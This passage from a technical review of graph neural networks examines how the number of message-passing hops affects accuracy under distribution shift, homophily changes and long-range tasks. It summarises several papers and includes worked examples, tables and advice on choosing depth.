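Suppose that a node in the 80% graph has only four same-class neighbours out of ten. Its first hop gives a factor of −0.2, which puts it on the wrong side of the cutoff. Later hops keep that sign but cancel noise, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. Under the same idealisation as before, accuracy on such nodes is 38% after one hop, 27% after two and 13% after three. For nodes whose ten neighbours all share their class, the figures are 94%, 99.9% and almost 100%. Extra hops therefore raise accuracy on nodes that fit the graph's pattern and lower it on those that don't.

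Deng and colleagues turned this into a limit on the generalisation gap for each group of test nodes. With enough training nodes, the main part of the limit is proportional to

(ρ/σ²) × (ε + ρ(p_S − p_m)Γ)

Here ρ is the distance between the class means, σ² is the variance of the averaged features, and ε measures how far the group's averaged features are from those of the nearest training nodes. The share of same-class neighbours is p_S in the training set and p_m in the test group, and Γ is the factor (p̄ − q̄)^(L−1) from above. (The theorem itself averages the powers instead of taking the power of the average, but the proof leads to the second version.)

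The limit is higher for groups with less homophily than the training set and lower for groups with more. This difference usually grows with depth because, although Γ shrinks, as Deng and colleagues emphasise, σ² usually shrinks faster. In the ten-neighbour graph, each hop multiplies Γ by 0.6 and σ² by a tenth, so the amount added to the limit for low-homophily groups grows sixfold. Like the depth-dependent limits for trained layers, this one soon becomes too large to predict an actual error, so its direction is more useful than its size.

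Their experiments on real graphs compared deeper and shallower versions of five architectures, separately for nodes with more and with less homophily than the training average. Deeper SGC and GCN models always did worse on the low-homophily nodes, as the block model predicts. Deeper GAT and GCNII models sometimes did better on them, and deeper ACMGCN models consistently did. ACMGCN can pass on the difference between a node and its neighbours as well as their average, so it can still use neighbours from other classes. The harm to low-homophily nodes therefore comes partly from averaging, not only from using more hops.

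ACMGCN still showed the trade-off. On amazon-ratings, a network of Amazon products, its six-layer version fitted the training nodes better than its two-layer version but did worse on high-homophily test nodes. Deng and colleagues suspect that training the shallow and deep parts of a model together lets the shallow parts overfit to noise from distant hops, because corrections for the deep parts also pass through the shallow ones. This is speculation from one model on one dataset, and ordinary overfitting in a larger network would produce the same pattern.

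### Choosing the number of hops for each node

Deng and colleagues' method, Moscat, trains seven models separately, with zero to six layers, then trains a small network on held-out nodes to weight their predictions for each node. On Penn94, a university social network, the best single SGC model got 81.2%, a simple average of the seven models' predictions got 80.2%, and Moscat got 84.8%.

Moscat got 82.2% when it combined seven models of the same depth, so most of the improvement came from combining different depths. When it learned the weights from the same nodes the models were trained on, it got 77.7%, worse than the best single model. An overfitted model looks reliable on its own training nodes, so the weighting network gives it too much weight. Moscat normally learns the weights from validation labels, but a version without those extra labels also reached 84.8%.

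The method also gave larger and more varied weights to the models with zero or one layer than to deeper ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that distant neighbourhoods overlap so much that the deep models have little information to tell nodes apart.

These results concern homophily that varies within a graph, not a change between graphs. On at least four of the eight main datasets, Deng and colleagues chose the test nodes at random, so the training set contained every kind of node in about the same proportions as the test set. Held-out nodes then give good evidence of which depth suits which node. If homophily falls across the whole test graph, the weights could be wrong as well.

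### Experiments on shifted graphs

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, compared architectures on 11 datasets from GOOD, a benchmark in which the test nodes differ from the training nodes in a chosen respect, such as a paper's publication year or number of links. The difference is a covariate shift in some datasets and a concept shift in others. The researchers also measured each model on unshifted test nodes to calculate how much accuracy it lost under the shift.

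Their baseline was a GCN with one to three message-passing layers. They chose its depth for each dataset using unshifted validation nodes, then gave the other models the same settings. This makes the comparison between architectures fair, but all the models for a given dataset used the same number of hops. The table gives accuracy in percent on the shifted versions of the Arxiv citation graph, where all the models used three hops.

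| Shift | GCN | GAT | SGC | APPNP without residual | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication year, covariate | 70.4 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 69.2 |
| Publication year, concept | 62.5 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 63.5 |
| Number of links, covariate | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 55.4 |
| Number of links, concept | 60.1 | 63.1 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 64.3 |

GAT beat the GCN on ten of the 11 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on seven. Decoupling the hops from the trained layers had mixed results. APPNP without its residual connection beat the GCN on nine datasets, but SGC beat the GCN on only five. Guo and colleagues conclude that under distribution shift it is better to apply the trained layers before the averaging, as APPNP does, than after it. Adding the residual connection back to APPNP helped on some datasets and hurt on others. When the number of links shifted, it lowered the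 score by about 4 points on the covariate version of Arxiv and 1 point on the concept version.

A shift can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts in models with the same reach. Under the concept shift in the number of links, accuracy fell by 16.4 points for the GCN, 20.3 for SGC and 9.5 for APPNP. When Guo and colleagues removed the GCN's final trained layer, which does not change the number of hops, accuracy rose on eight of the 11 datasets. They think this layer fits the label distribution of the training data too closely. This is some evidence that an extra trained layer can hurt accuracy under shift, although the GCNs were all shallow.

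Their explanation for GAT's success is more tentative. They proved that a form of attention similar to GAT's follows the information bottleneck, a principle of discarding whatever does not help the prediction, and they conjecture that GAT does too. A simpler possibility is that attention can give less weight to neighbours whose features don't fit the node, which would slow the mixing of classes when homophily falls.

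Choosing the depth on unshifted nodes is realistic, because model builders often have no sample of the data the model will later be used on. This rule also gives three hops in the worked example, just before the neighbours stop being reliable.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization*, ran an experiment close to that example. Their block model had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with 50 features per node and 20 labelled nodes per class. In the training graph, the link probability was 0.5% for one kind of pair (same class or different class) and 0.05% for the other. In the test graphs, they moved these probabilities step by step to 0.25% and 0.3%, respectively.

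The average number of links hardly changes, at about 2.75 per node. If the larger probability applies within classes, as a graph with two communities requires, the share of same-class neighbours falls from 91% to 45%. (The paper labels the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the share rise from 9% to 55%.) Either way, the links are almost unrelated to class by the end. The accuracy of a GCN, a GAT, APPNP and GCNII fell steadily as the links changed, so neither attention nor a residual connection to the input prevented the loss. The experiment compared architectures, not depths, so it cannot confirm that each extra hop multiplies the damage.

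### Shifts between whole graphs

When each example is a whole graph, a misleading pattern can be a few hops away from the useful one. In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues built graphs by attaching a small motif, such as a house or a cycle, to a larger base graph. The task was to name the motif. In the training graphs, each motif usually came with a particular kind of base graph. For example, most houses were attached to a hexagon. The test graphs did not have this association.

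GCNs, with three layers by default, learned the association instead of the motif, and their accuracy dropped sharply as the association became stronger in the training data. Adding a similar association between the motif and the node features also misled them. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for rules that hold across several environments, did not solve the problem.

More hops may make this worse, because they mix features of the base graph into the vectors of the motif's nodes. But a network with too few hops might not recognise the motif at all. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues trained one network to pick out the part of the graph that determines the label, and a second to classify that part alone. This restricts the receptive field by content instead of distance. They suggest the same approach could work for single nodes, by searching for the relevant part of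 each node's neighbourhood.

A model whose score drops more under shift can still outperform one whose score drops less. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on molecules whose chemical skeletons were absent from the training data. On BACE, one of their molecular datasets, a GCN's ROC-AUC fell from 64.5% to 52.1%, just above the 50% expected from guessing. BGRL, a GNN pretrained without labels, fell almost twice as much, from 85.3% to 61.7%, but still scored well above the GCN.

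The ranking of the methods also changed with the type of shift. When the test nodes had fewer links than the training nodes, methods that use only the links lost the most accuracy, because they have no features to fall back on when a node has few neighbours. The benchmark compares methods, not depths, but its results suggest that the best depth may also depend on the type of shift.

### Message passing added only at test time

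The strongest evidence for hops comes from a model trained without them. In *Graph Neural Networks Are Inherently Good Generalizers*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network on the features of each node alone. At test time, they inserted averaging steps between its layers without changing any weights. The table gives accuracy in percent on nodes outside the training graph.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Same network, averaging added at test time | GCN |
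|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 55.3 | 75.9 | 74.8 |
| CiteSeer | 56.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| PubMed | 70.8 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| Photo | 75.6 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Computers | 63.1 | 78.1 | 78.8 |

On these graphs, the added steps gave the ordinary network almost exactly the accuracy of a GCN. On the larger Arxiv graph, they closed only part of the accuracy gap. An ordinary network got 53.9%, the same network with APPNP-style averaging at test time got 63.3%, and APPNP without its residual connection got 69.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of a GNN's advantage in node classification comes from the effect of averaging on unseen nodes, and less from what the network learns about the graph in training.

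In the block model, a classifier trained on the raw features learns to put its cutoff halfway between the classes. That cutoff stays correct after any number of hops, as long as most neighbours share a node's class. Adding three hops at test time would therefore raise accuracy from 69% to 99.97% on the graph where 80% of neighbours share a node's class. On the graph where 60% do, it would lower accuracy to 55%.

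Training without the links also has an advantage when they are unreliable. Yang and colleagues report that their model sometimes beat the corresponding GNN by a large margin when the graph contained noisy edges. A network trained without the links cannot fit its weights to random ones, although those links still affect its averages at test time.

Yang and colleagues also analysed what happens as the features of the test nodes move away from those of the training nodes. Far outside the training data, very wide ordinary networks and GNNs both approach linear functions, but GNNs do so more slowly, by a factor that depends on the number of neighbours and how similar their features are. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that GNNs have more potential to cope with test nodes just outside the training range. But a function that becomes linear more slowly is not necessarily more accurate, because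 accuracy depends on the true rule. They measured accuracy on new nodes in familiar graphs, so their results do not test this prediction.

### Adjusting the hops to the new graph

If message passing can be postponed until test time, the number of hops can be chosen then too, but this requires some knowledge of the new graph. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues' survey, work on distribution shift differs mainly in how much of the new graph a method can use. In out-of-distribution generalisation, the model sees nothing of the new graph during training. In training-time adaptation, it has both graphs from the start, usually with few or no labels for the new one. In test-time adaptation, the method adjusts an already trained model using only the new graph.

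In the worked example, we could detect most of the changes from the new graph without any labels. The average feature would show a shared shift, and a count of links would show a change in the number of neighbours. The share of same-class neighbours (homophily) is harder to measure because it depends on the missing labels. The survey notes that methods for adapting to a new graph typically assume that the rule connecting inputs to labels has not changed. That assumption excludes the fall in homophily, the shift that makes three hops a bad choice in the example.

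A model's own predictions could give a rough estimate of the share of links that join nodes of the same class. The classifier without hops, which is right 69% of the time on either graph, would predict the same class at both ends of about 54% of the links in the 80% graph and 51% in the 60% graph. This difference is small but detectable in a graph with 5,000 links. The model could then use three hops on the first graph and none on the second. A weaker classifier would bring the two figures closer together, and if it made similar errors on neighbouring nodes, the estimate would be too high.

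## When one hop is enough and when a task needs more

The best number of hops depends on the task as well as the graph. Some labels depend only on a node's direct neighbours, and others on nodes many hops away.

### How far a task reaches

A task's reach is the smallest number of hops needed to reach everything a node's label depends on. For example, if the label is a paper's number of citation links, the reach is one. If the features are noisy, no neighbourhood determines the label exactly, and the practical reach is the distance beyond which adding nodes barely improves the best possible prediction. In the earlier block model with 1,000 nodes, that distance was three hops.

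Message passing moves information one hop per layer, so if a task needs information from more hops away than the network has layers, no choice of weights can solve it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica use two toy graphs to show that homophily is a poor guide to how many hops a task needs.

The fully heterophilic graph described earlier has a reach of one. Suppose two nodes of class A each link to the same three nodes of class B, and every node has the feature 1. Summing over neighbours gives 3 for the class A nodes and 2 for the class B nodes, so one layer classifies all five correctly.

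In the other toy graph, a node's class depends on whether it is more than five hops from a particular node s. A network with only a few layers could never solve this task perfectly, even though almost all neighbours share a class and the usual advice would therefore be to use a few layers. For example, suppose the graph is a chain of 20 nodes that starts at s, and only s has a mark in its features. Eighteen of the 19 edges join nodes of the same class. A two-layer network can recognise the nodes within two hops of s, but it cannot distinguish the nodes at three, four and five hops from those at six or seven.

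| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica conclude that heterophilic datasets do not automatically test whether a model can use distant information. Researchers have often used them for that purpose.

### Why a one-hop model has an advantage on local tasks

If a task has a reach of one, a deeper network must learn to ignore the extra hops. Take a two-layer network without activations, with one feature x per node and separate weights for a node (a₁ and a₂) and for its neighbours (b₁ and b₂). Its output is

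a₁a₂x + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)Sx + b₁b₂S²x

where S sums over neighbours, so S²x contains the features of the neighbours' neighbours. To use the first hop but not the second, training must make exactly one of b₁ and b₂ zero. With L layers, it must do this for all but one of the neighbour weights. A one-layer network has no such term to remove. A plain two-layer GCN, which has no separate neighbour weights, cannot remove it at all.

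A model can learn to ignore useless extra hops if it has enough labels, but with few labels it often can't. On Cora, a model with separate weights for each hop gains 1,433 weights per class with every added hop, and it has only 140 labelled papers to learn them from. Some words in distant papers will match the labels by chance. In experiments by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, networks relied on random edges, which suggests that training doesn't reliably set unneeded weights to zero.

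More labels from the same graph may not help under distribution shift either. A misleading pattern that holds throughout the training graph looks useful however many nodes have labels, as the hexagons did when most houses were attached to one. A one-hop model cannot learn the pattern if it is in features two or more hops away.

A one-hop model also loses the noise reduction that distant nodes provide. In the block model with weak features, three hops were far more accurate than one. One hop therefore makes the most sense when a node's own features and those of its direct neighbours already predict its class well.

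### Controlled shallowness

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing representation learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Sousa Gomes (2025) argues for "controlled shallowness", which means using only as many layers as the task needs. The main experiment trained GCNs with an initial residual connection on 11 datasets, at eight depths from 1 to 128 layers. It compared them with a plain GCN, usually of one or two layers, and with a two-layer network that ignores the graph. The table gives accuracy in percent on five of the datasets, using the best residual strength at each depth.

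| Dataset | No graph | Plain GCN | Residual GCN, 1 layer | 2 layers | 128 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 68 | 82 | 84 | 82 | 81 |
| PubMed | 86 | 87 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Chameleon | 50 | 60 | 49 | 55 | 54 |
| Actor | 35 | 27 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Texas | 82 | 59 | 51 | 78 | 80 |

On every dataset, a residual GCN with one or two layers did as well as deeper ones, within the limits of the statistical test. One layer was enough on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and two co-author networks. However, the test could easily miss a small benefit from depth. On Texas, a small network of university web pages, accuracy varied by about 5 points between runs, so a 3-point gain would be hard to detect.

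The one-layer model did very badly on Texas and two similar datasets, Cornell and Wisconsin. The network with no hops did much better, so the problem can't be that one hop reaches too few nodes. The one-layer model has a single trained layer, which receives a node's own features already mixed with its neighbours'. A one-hop model therefore also needs a good way of combining a node's features with its neighbours'.

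Sousa Gomes then trained a simple classifier on the vectors from each layer of the deep networks and measured how similar the layers were to one another. In the residual GCN and GCNII, the vectors from many early layers predicted the classes no better than chance. On Texas, only the last three or four layers improved the predictions, however deep the network was. In networks with gradient gating, long runs of layers produced nearly identical vectors.

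This is direct evidence for the earlier suspicion about Park and colleagues' 1,024-layer networks, that a very deep network can stay accurate by using only a few of its layers. Sousa Gomes suggests that the residual connections make this possible by letting later layers start again from the original features. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment did not test whether the network would have useless layers without those connections.

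The thesis also includes a case where more layers helped. In it, a model called EGNN predicts physical properties of the roughly 130,000 small molecules in the QM9 dataset, using the types and positions of their atoms. It had a lower error with seven layers than with two or twelve on all six properties tested. For the dipole moment, the errors were 0.029 with seven layers, 0.071 with two and 0.048 with twelve.

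The seven-layer results come from EGNN's original paper, while Sousa Gomes trained the other two versions with different code, which weakens this comparison. The comparison also shows little about hops, because every atom in EGNN receives messages from every other atom, so one layer already covers the whole molecule. The gain from two layers to seven must come from the additional trained layers and repeated exchanges between the same atoms.

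### One layer in recommendation

A recommender system can represent its data as a graph that links each user to the items they have chosen. In *Towards A Tri-View Diffusion Framework for Recommendation*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) deliberately use only one round of message passing in their model, TV-Diff. They compare this with averaging the results of several rounds, as the popular model LightGCN does.

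The argument uses the eigenvalues of the graph. One round multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by μ, while an equal average over three rounds multiplies it by (μ + μ² + μ³)/3. For μ = 0.9 these factors are 0.90 and 0.81, so the pattern loses little from the extra rounds. For μ = 0.3 they are 0.30 and 0.14, so the extra rounds remove more than half of what one round would have kept. The extra rounds therefore weaken the finer patterns, which have smaller eigenvalues, and make the scores of different items more alike.

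The proof concerns how smooth the scores are, and smoother scores are not always worse, because the finer patterns that smoothing removes could be individual tastes or noise. TV-Diff beat LightGCN on all five datasets, but it also used a different training objective and picked negative examples (items the user has not chosen) differently. No experiment varied the number of layers, so the results do not show that one layer is best.

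One round may also be enough here because TV-Diff trains a separate set of weights for every user and every item, a reason that does not apply to most graphs. An item that a user has not yet chosen is at least three hops away, through another item and another user. TV-Diff can still score it because these weights can store what a longer-range network would have to collect by message passing. But the weights belong to particular users and items, so we can't simply apply the model to a new graph.

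### Shortest paths

Finding shortest paths is a task with a known reach. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source node to every other node by repeating

d′ᵥ = min (dᵤ + wᵤᵥ), over u = v and all neighbours u of v

where dᵤ is the best distance found so far for node u and wᵤᵥ is the length of the edge (zero if u = v). After K steps, each node has the length of the shortest route that uses at most K edges. Each step needs information only from direct neighbours, so it corresponds to one layer of message passing, and K steps need at least K layers.

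Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied networks that take the minimum over neighbours instead of an average. Their training loss is the average error plus a penalty η for every weight that is not zero. Suppose the network has L layers, each with two small networks inside that are m layers deep. They proved that it needs exactly

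mL + mK + K

non-zero weights to carry out K steps, provided L is at least K. For two steps with L = 2 and m = 2, that is ten weights. The penalty removes any others, so the network has no spare weights with which to learn quirks of the training graphs.

The guarantee requires a particular small set of training graphs, mostly simple chains. If the loss is within a small ε of its lowest possible value, the network's answer on any other graph, of any size, is within a fraction Mε of the correct K-step distance, where M is the number of training-graph nodes that the source can reach. With M = 100 and ε = 0.0001, every answer is within 1% of the correct distance. Nerem and colleagues report that networks trained by gradient descent reached such solutions and extrapolated in practice.

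Depth did no harm here, even with more layers than the task needed. The minimum does not blur classes as an average does, and the labels contain no noise. The penalty also matters. In the earlier example from Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, ordinary training favoured the weights 1 and 5, although 26 and 0 would have worked on any graph. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights favours 26 and 0.

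In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced that penalty with the sum of the absolute weights, which is easier to minimise. That sum is 6 for the weights 1 and 5 and 26 for the weights 26 and 0, so it would favour 1 and 5, the wrong solution in this example. It worked for shortest paths, but a sparsity penalty does not always remove unneeded hops.

The guarantee also covers graphs of any size, but only for paths of limited length. On a large road map, a three-layer network would give correct distances only for routes of up to three edges. Applying the trained network again to its own output would extend this limit by three edges each time, but would also add a little error.

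### Over-squashing

A network needs at least as many layers as the task's reach, but that is not always enough, because distant information can get lost on the way. In a loop-free graph with ten neighbours per node, 7,290 nodes are exactly four hops away. If a task required a separate yes-or-no fact about each of them, a vector of 64 32-bit numbers could not hold them all, because it has only 2,048 bits. This is over-squashing, and no training method can avoid it with a vector of that size.

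The shortest-path network avoids over-squashing because each node needs to keep only one number, the smallest distance so far. The problem therefore depends on how much information has to reach a node as well as how far it has to travel.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that researchers use "over-squashing" for two different problems. A computational bottleneck is a large number of messages feeding into one node's vector. A topological bottleneck is a narrow passage in the graph, such as a single edge between two large groups. A grid has no narrow passage, but its computational bottleneck grows quickly with the number of layers. By their definition, a node away from the grid's border receives 4 × 5^(k−1) messages over k layers, because a distant node counts once for every route its messages can take. With five layers, that is 2,500 messages from only 60 different nodes. A hub with thousands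 of neighbours is a computational bottleneck after a single layer, so over-squashing can affect even shallow networks.

The number of messages overstates how much information a vector has to hold, since repeated messages carry the same features. But repetition affects how much weight each node gets. In the chain of 20 nodes, a node five hops from s receives 0.5% of the mark at s after five rounds of GCN averaging, because there is only one route of that length. After six rounds it receives 1.1%, because the message can now stay at one node for a round. Without noise, any amount above zero is enough to detect the mark, but with noisy features a slightly deeper network could do better than one with exactly as many layers as the task needs hops.

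Fixing one of the two bottlenecks can worsen the other. Adding edges shortens the route between distant nodes, but it also adds messages if the number of layers stays the same. Removing messages reduces crowding at a node but could cut the only connection between two groups of nodes. This may be one reason changing the graph's edges did not consistently help in Kormann and colleagues' tests.

Another approach keeps the hops separate. *HOPPER* (Herath, Gopakumar and Sahu, 2026) builds on models that compute one vector per node for each hop, then pass the sequence to a second network. These models can use more hops without adding trained layers, and the vectors for distant hops do not have to overwrite those for near ones. HOPPER also learns how to build the sequence. It had the best results on two tasks in ECHO-Synth, a benchmark for long-range information: shortest paths from a source, and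 eccentricity, the distance from a node to the farthest node in the graph. However, HOPPER also lets every node attend directly to every other, so its results do not come from message passing alone.

### How to choose the number of hops

The number of hops a real task needs is usually unknown, so it has to be found by experiment. A sensible first step is to compare a GNN with a network that ignores the graph, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend.

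Sousa Gomes adds a test that randomises the links or shuffles the features between nodes. On an artificial graph with informative links and features, a two-layer GCN got 96% accuracy and a network that ignored the graph got 92%. With random links, the GCN fell to 69%, while the network without the graph got 90%. With shuffled features, the GCN got 61% and the network without the graph got 50%, which is chance. A GNN whose accuracy barely changes when the links are randomised gains little from them.

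These comparisons can fail in several ways. A GCN may lose to the network without a graph because it combines neighbours badly, even though the links are informative. The result can also depend on the set-up. On Chameleon, the network without the graph scored 43% and the GCN 39% in one chapter of the thesis, but in another they scored 50% and 60%. And if a GNN wins, the comparison shows that some hops help, but not how many. In the chain of 20 nodes, a two-layer network scores 10 points higher than one that ignores the links, but the task needs five layers.

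The next check is to measure how often nodes share a class at each distance. Guzun (2026) did this in a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Per-Node 𝑘-Hop Label Homophily Predicts GNN Accuracy in Multi-Label Node Classification*, on three graphs whose nodes can have several labels. For each node, Guzun measured the average overlap between its labels and those of the nodes exactly k hops away, then correlated this with how well a GCN or GAT predicted the node's labels.

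| Correlation with GCN performance | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanGo (proteins) | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| DBLP (citations and authors) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| PPI (proteins) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Agreement at two hops was the best predictor for the GCN on all three graphs, although average agreement was highest at one hop. Guzun's explanation is that a node has few direct neighbours, so one unusual link can distort the average, whereas it usually has many more nodes two hops away.

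Measuring each distance separately matters because pooling distances can make the range look much longer. When Guzun pooled all nodes within k hops on PPI, the correlation kept rising to 0.91 at four hops, but nodes exactly four hops away had a correlation of only 0.43.

The earlier formula |2h − 1| × √m can weigh agreement against the number of nodes at each distance, where h is the share of same-class nodes at exactly that distance and m is the number of nodes there. At one hop in the 1,000-node graph, it gives 1.9 times the separation of a single node's features. This rises to 3.4 times at two hops and 6.1 at three, then drops to 1.2 at four, where only about 90 nodes are left. The formula assumes that noise is independent across nodes, so it will overestimate the gain on most real graphs.

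Guzun's correlations do not directly show which depth is best, because two-hop agreement was a better predictor than one-hop agreement even for one-layer networks, which receive no information from two hops away. Two-hop agreement may therefore indicate which nodes are easy to classify rather than how far away a model's information needs to come from.

Guzun's artificial graphs are better evidence that a second hop can be essential. Each graph was a set of separate stars with noise for features, and the outer nodes of a star tended to share labels with one another but not with the hub. As the outer nodes' labels agreed more often, a one-layer GCN stayed at chance, with an F1 score of 0.47, while GCNs with at least three layers reached about 0.96.

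Label agreement can mislead in both of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica's toy graphs. In one, agreement is zero at one hop, even though one layer solves the task. In the other, a chain of 20 nodes, agreement falls from 95% at one hop to 67% at five, even though the label depends on a node five hops away. Measuring agreement also requires labels, and with 20 labelled nodes per class, there may be very few labelled pairs at short distances.

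The most direct way to find out how many hops a task needs is to train models with different numbers of hops and compare them on validation data similar to the data the model will be used on. For a citation network, the validation set could be the most recent year of papers. Decoupled models such as SGC or APPNP are useful for this comparison because a training failure is less likely to be mistaken for harm from the hops.

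Choosing the depth on validation data works only if those data shift in the same way as the test data. In the earlier comparison of six test graphs, three hops were best when the features became noisier, but using no hops was best when homophily fell to 60%, so validating against the wrong shift would lead to the wrong depth. Small validation sets are also unreliable. With 100 labelled nodes, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, which is larger than the difference in accuracy between many depths.

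A search over depths can also stop too early. If a label depends only on a node exactly five hops away, models with one to four hops will all do no better than chance, so the results of a search that ends at three won't show that more hops would help. When there is a specific reason to expect long-range dependence, as with distances in a road network, the search should extend at least to the expected range, even if the first few hops don't improve the results.
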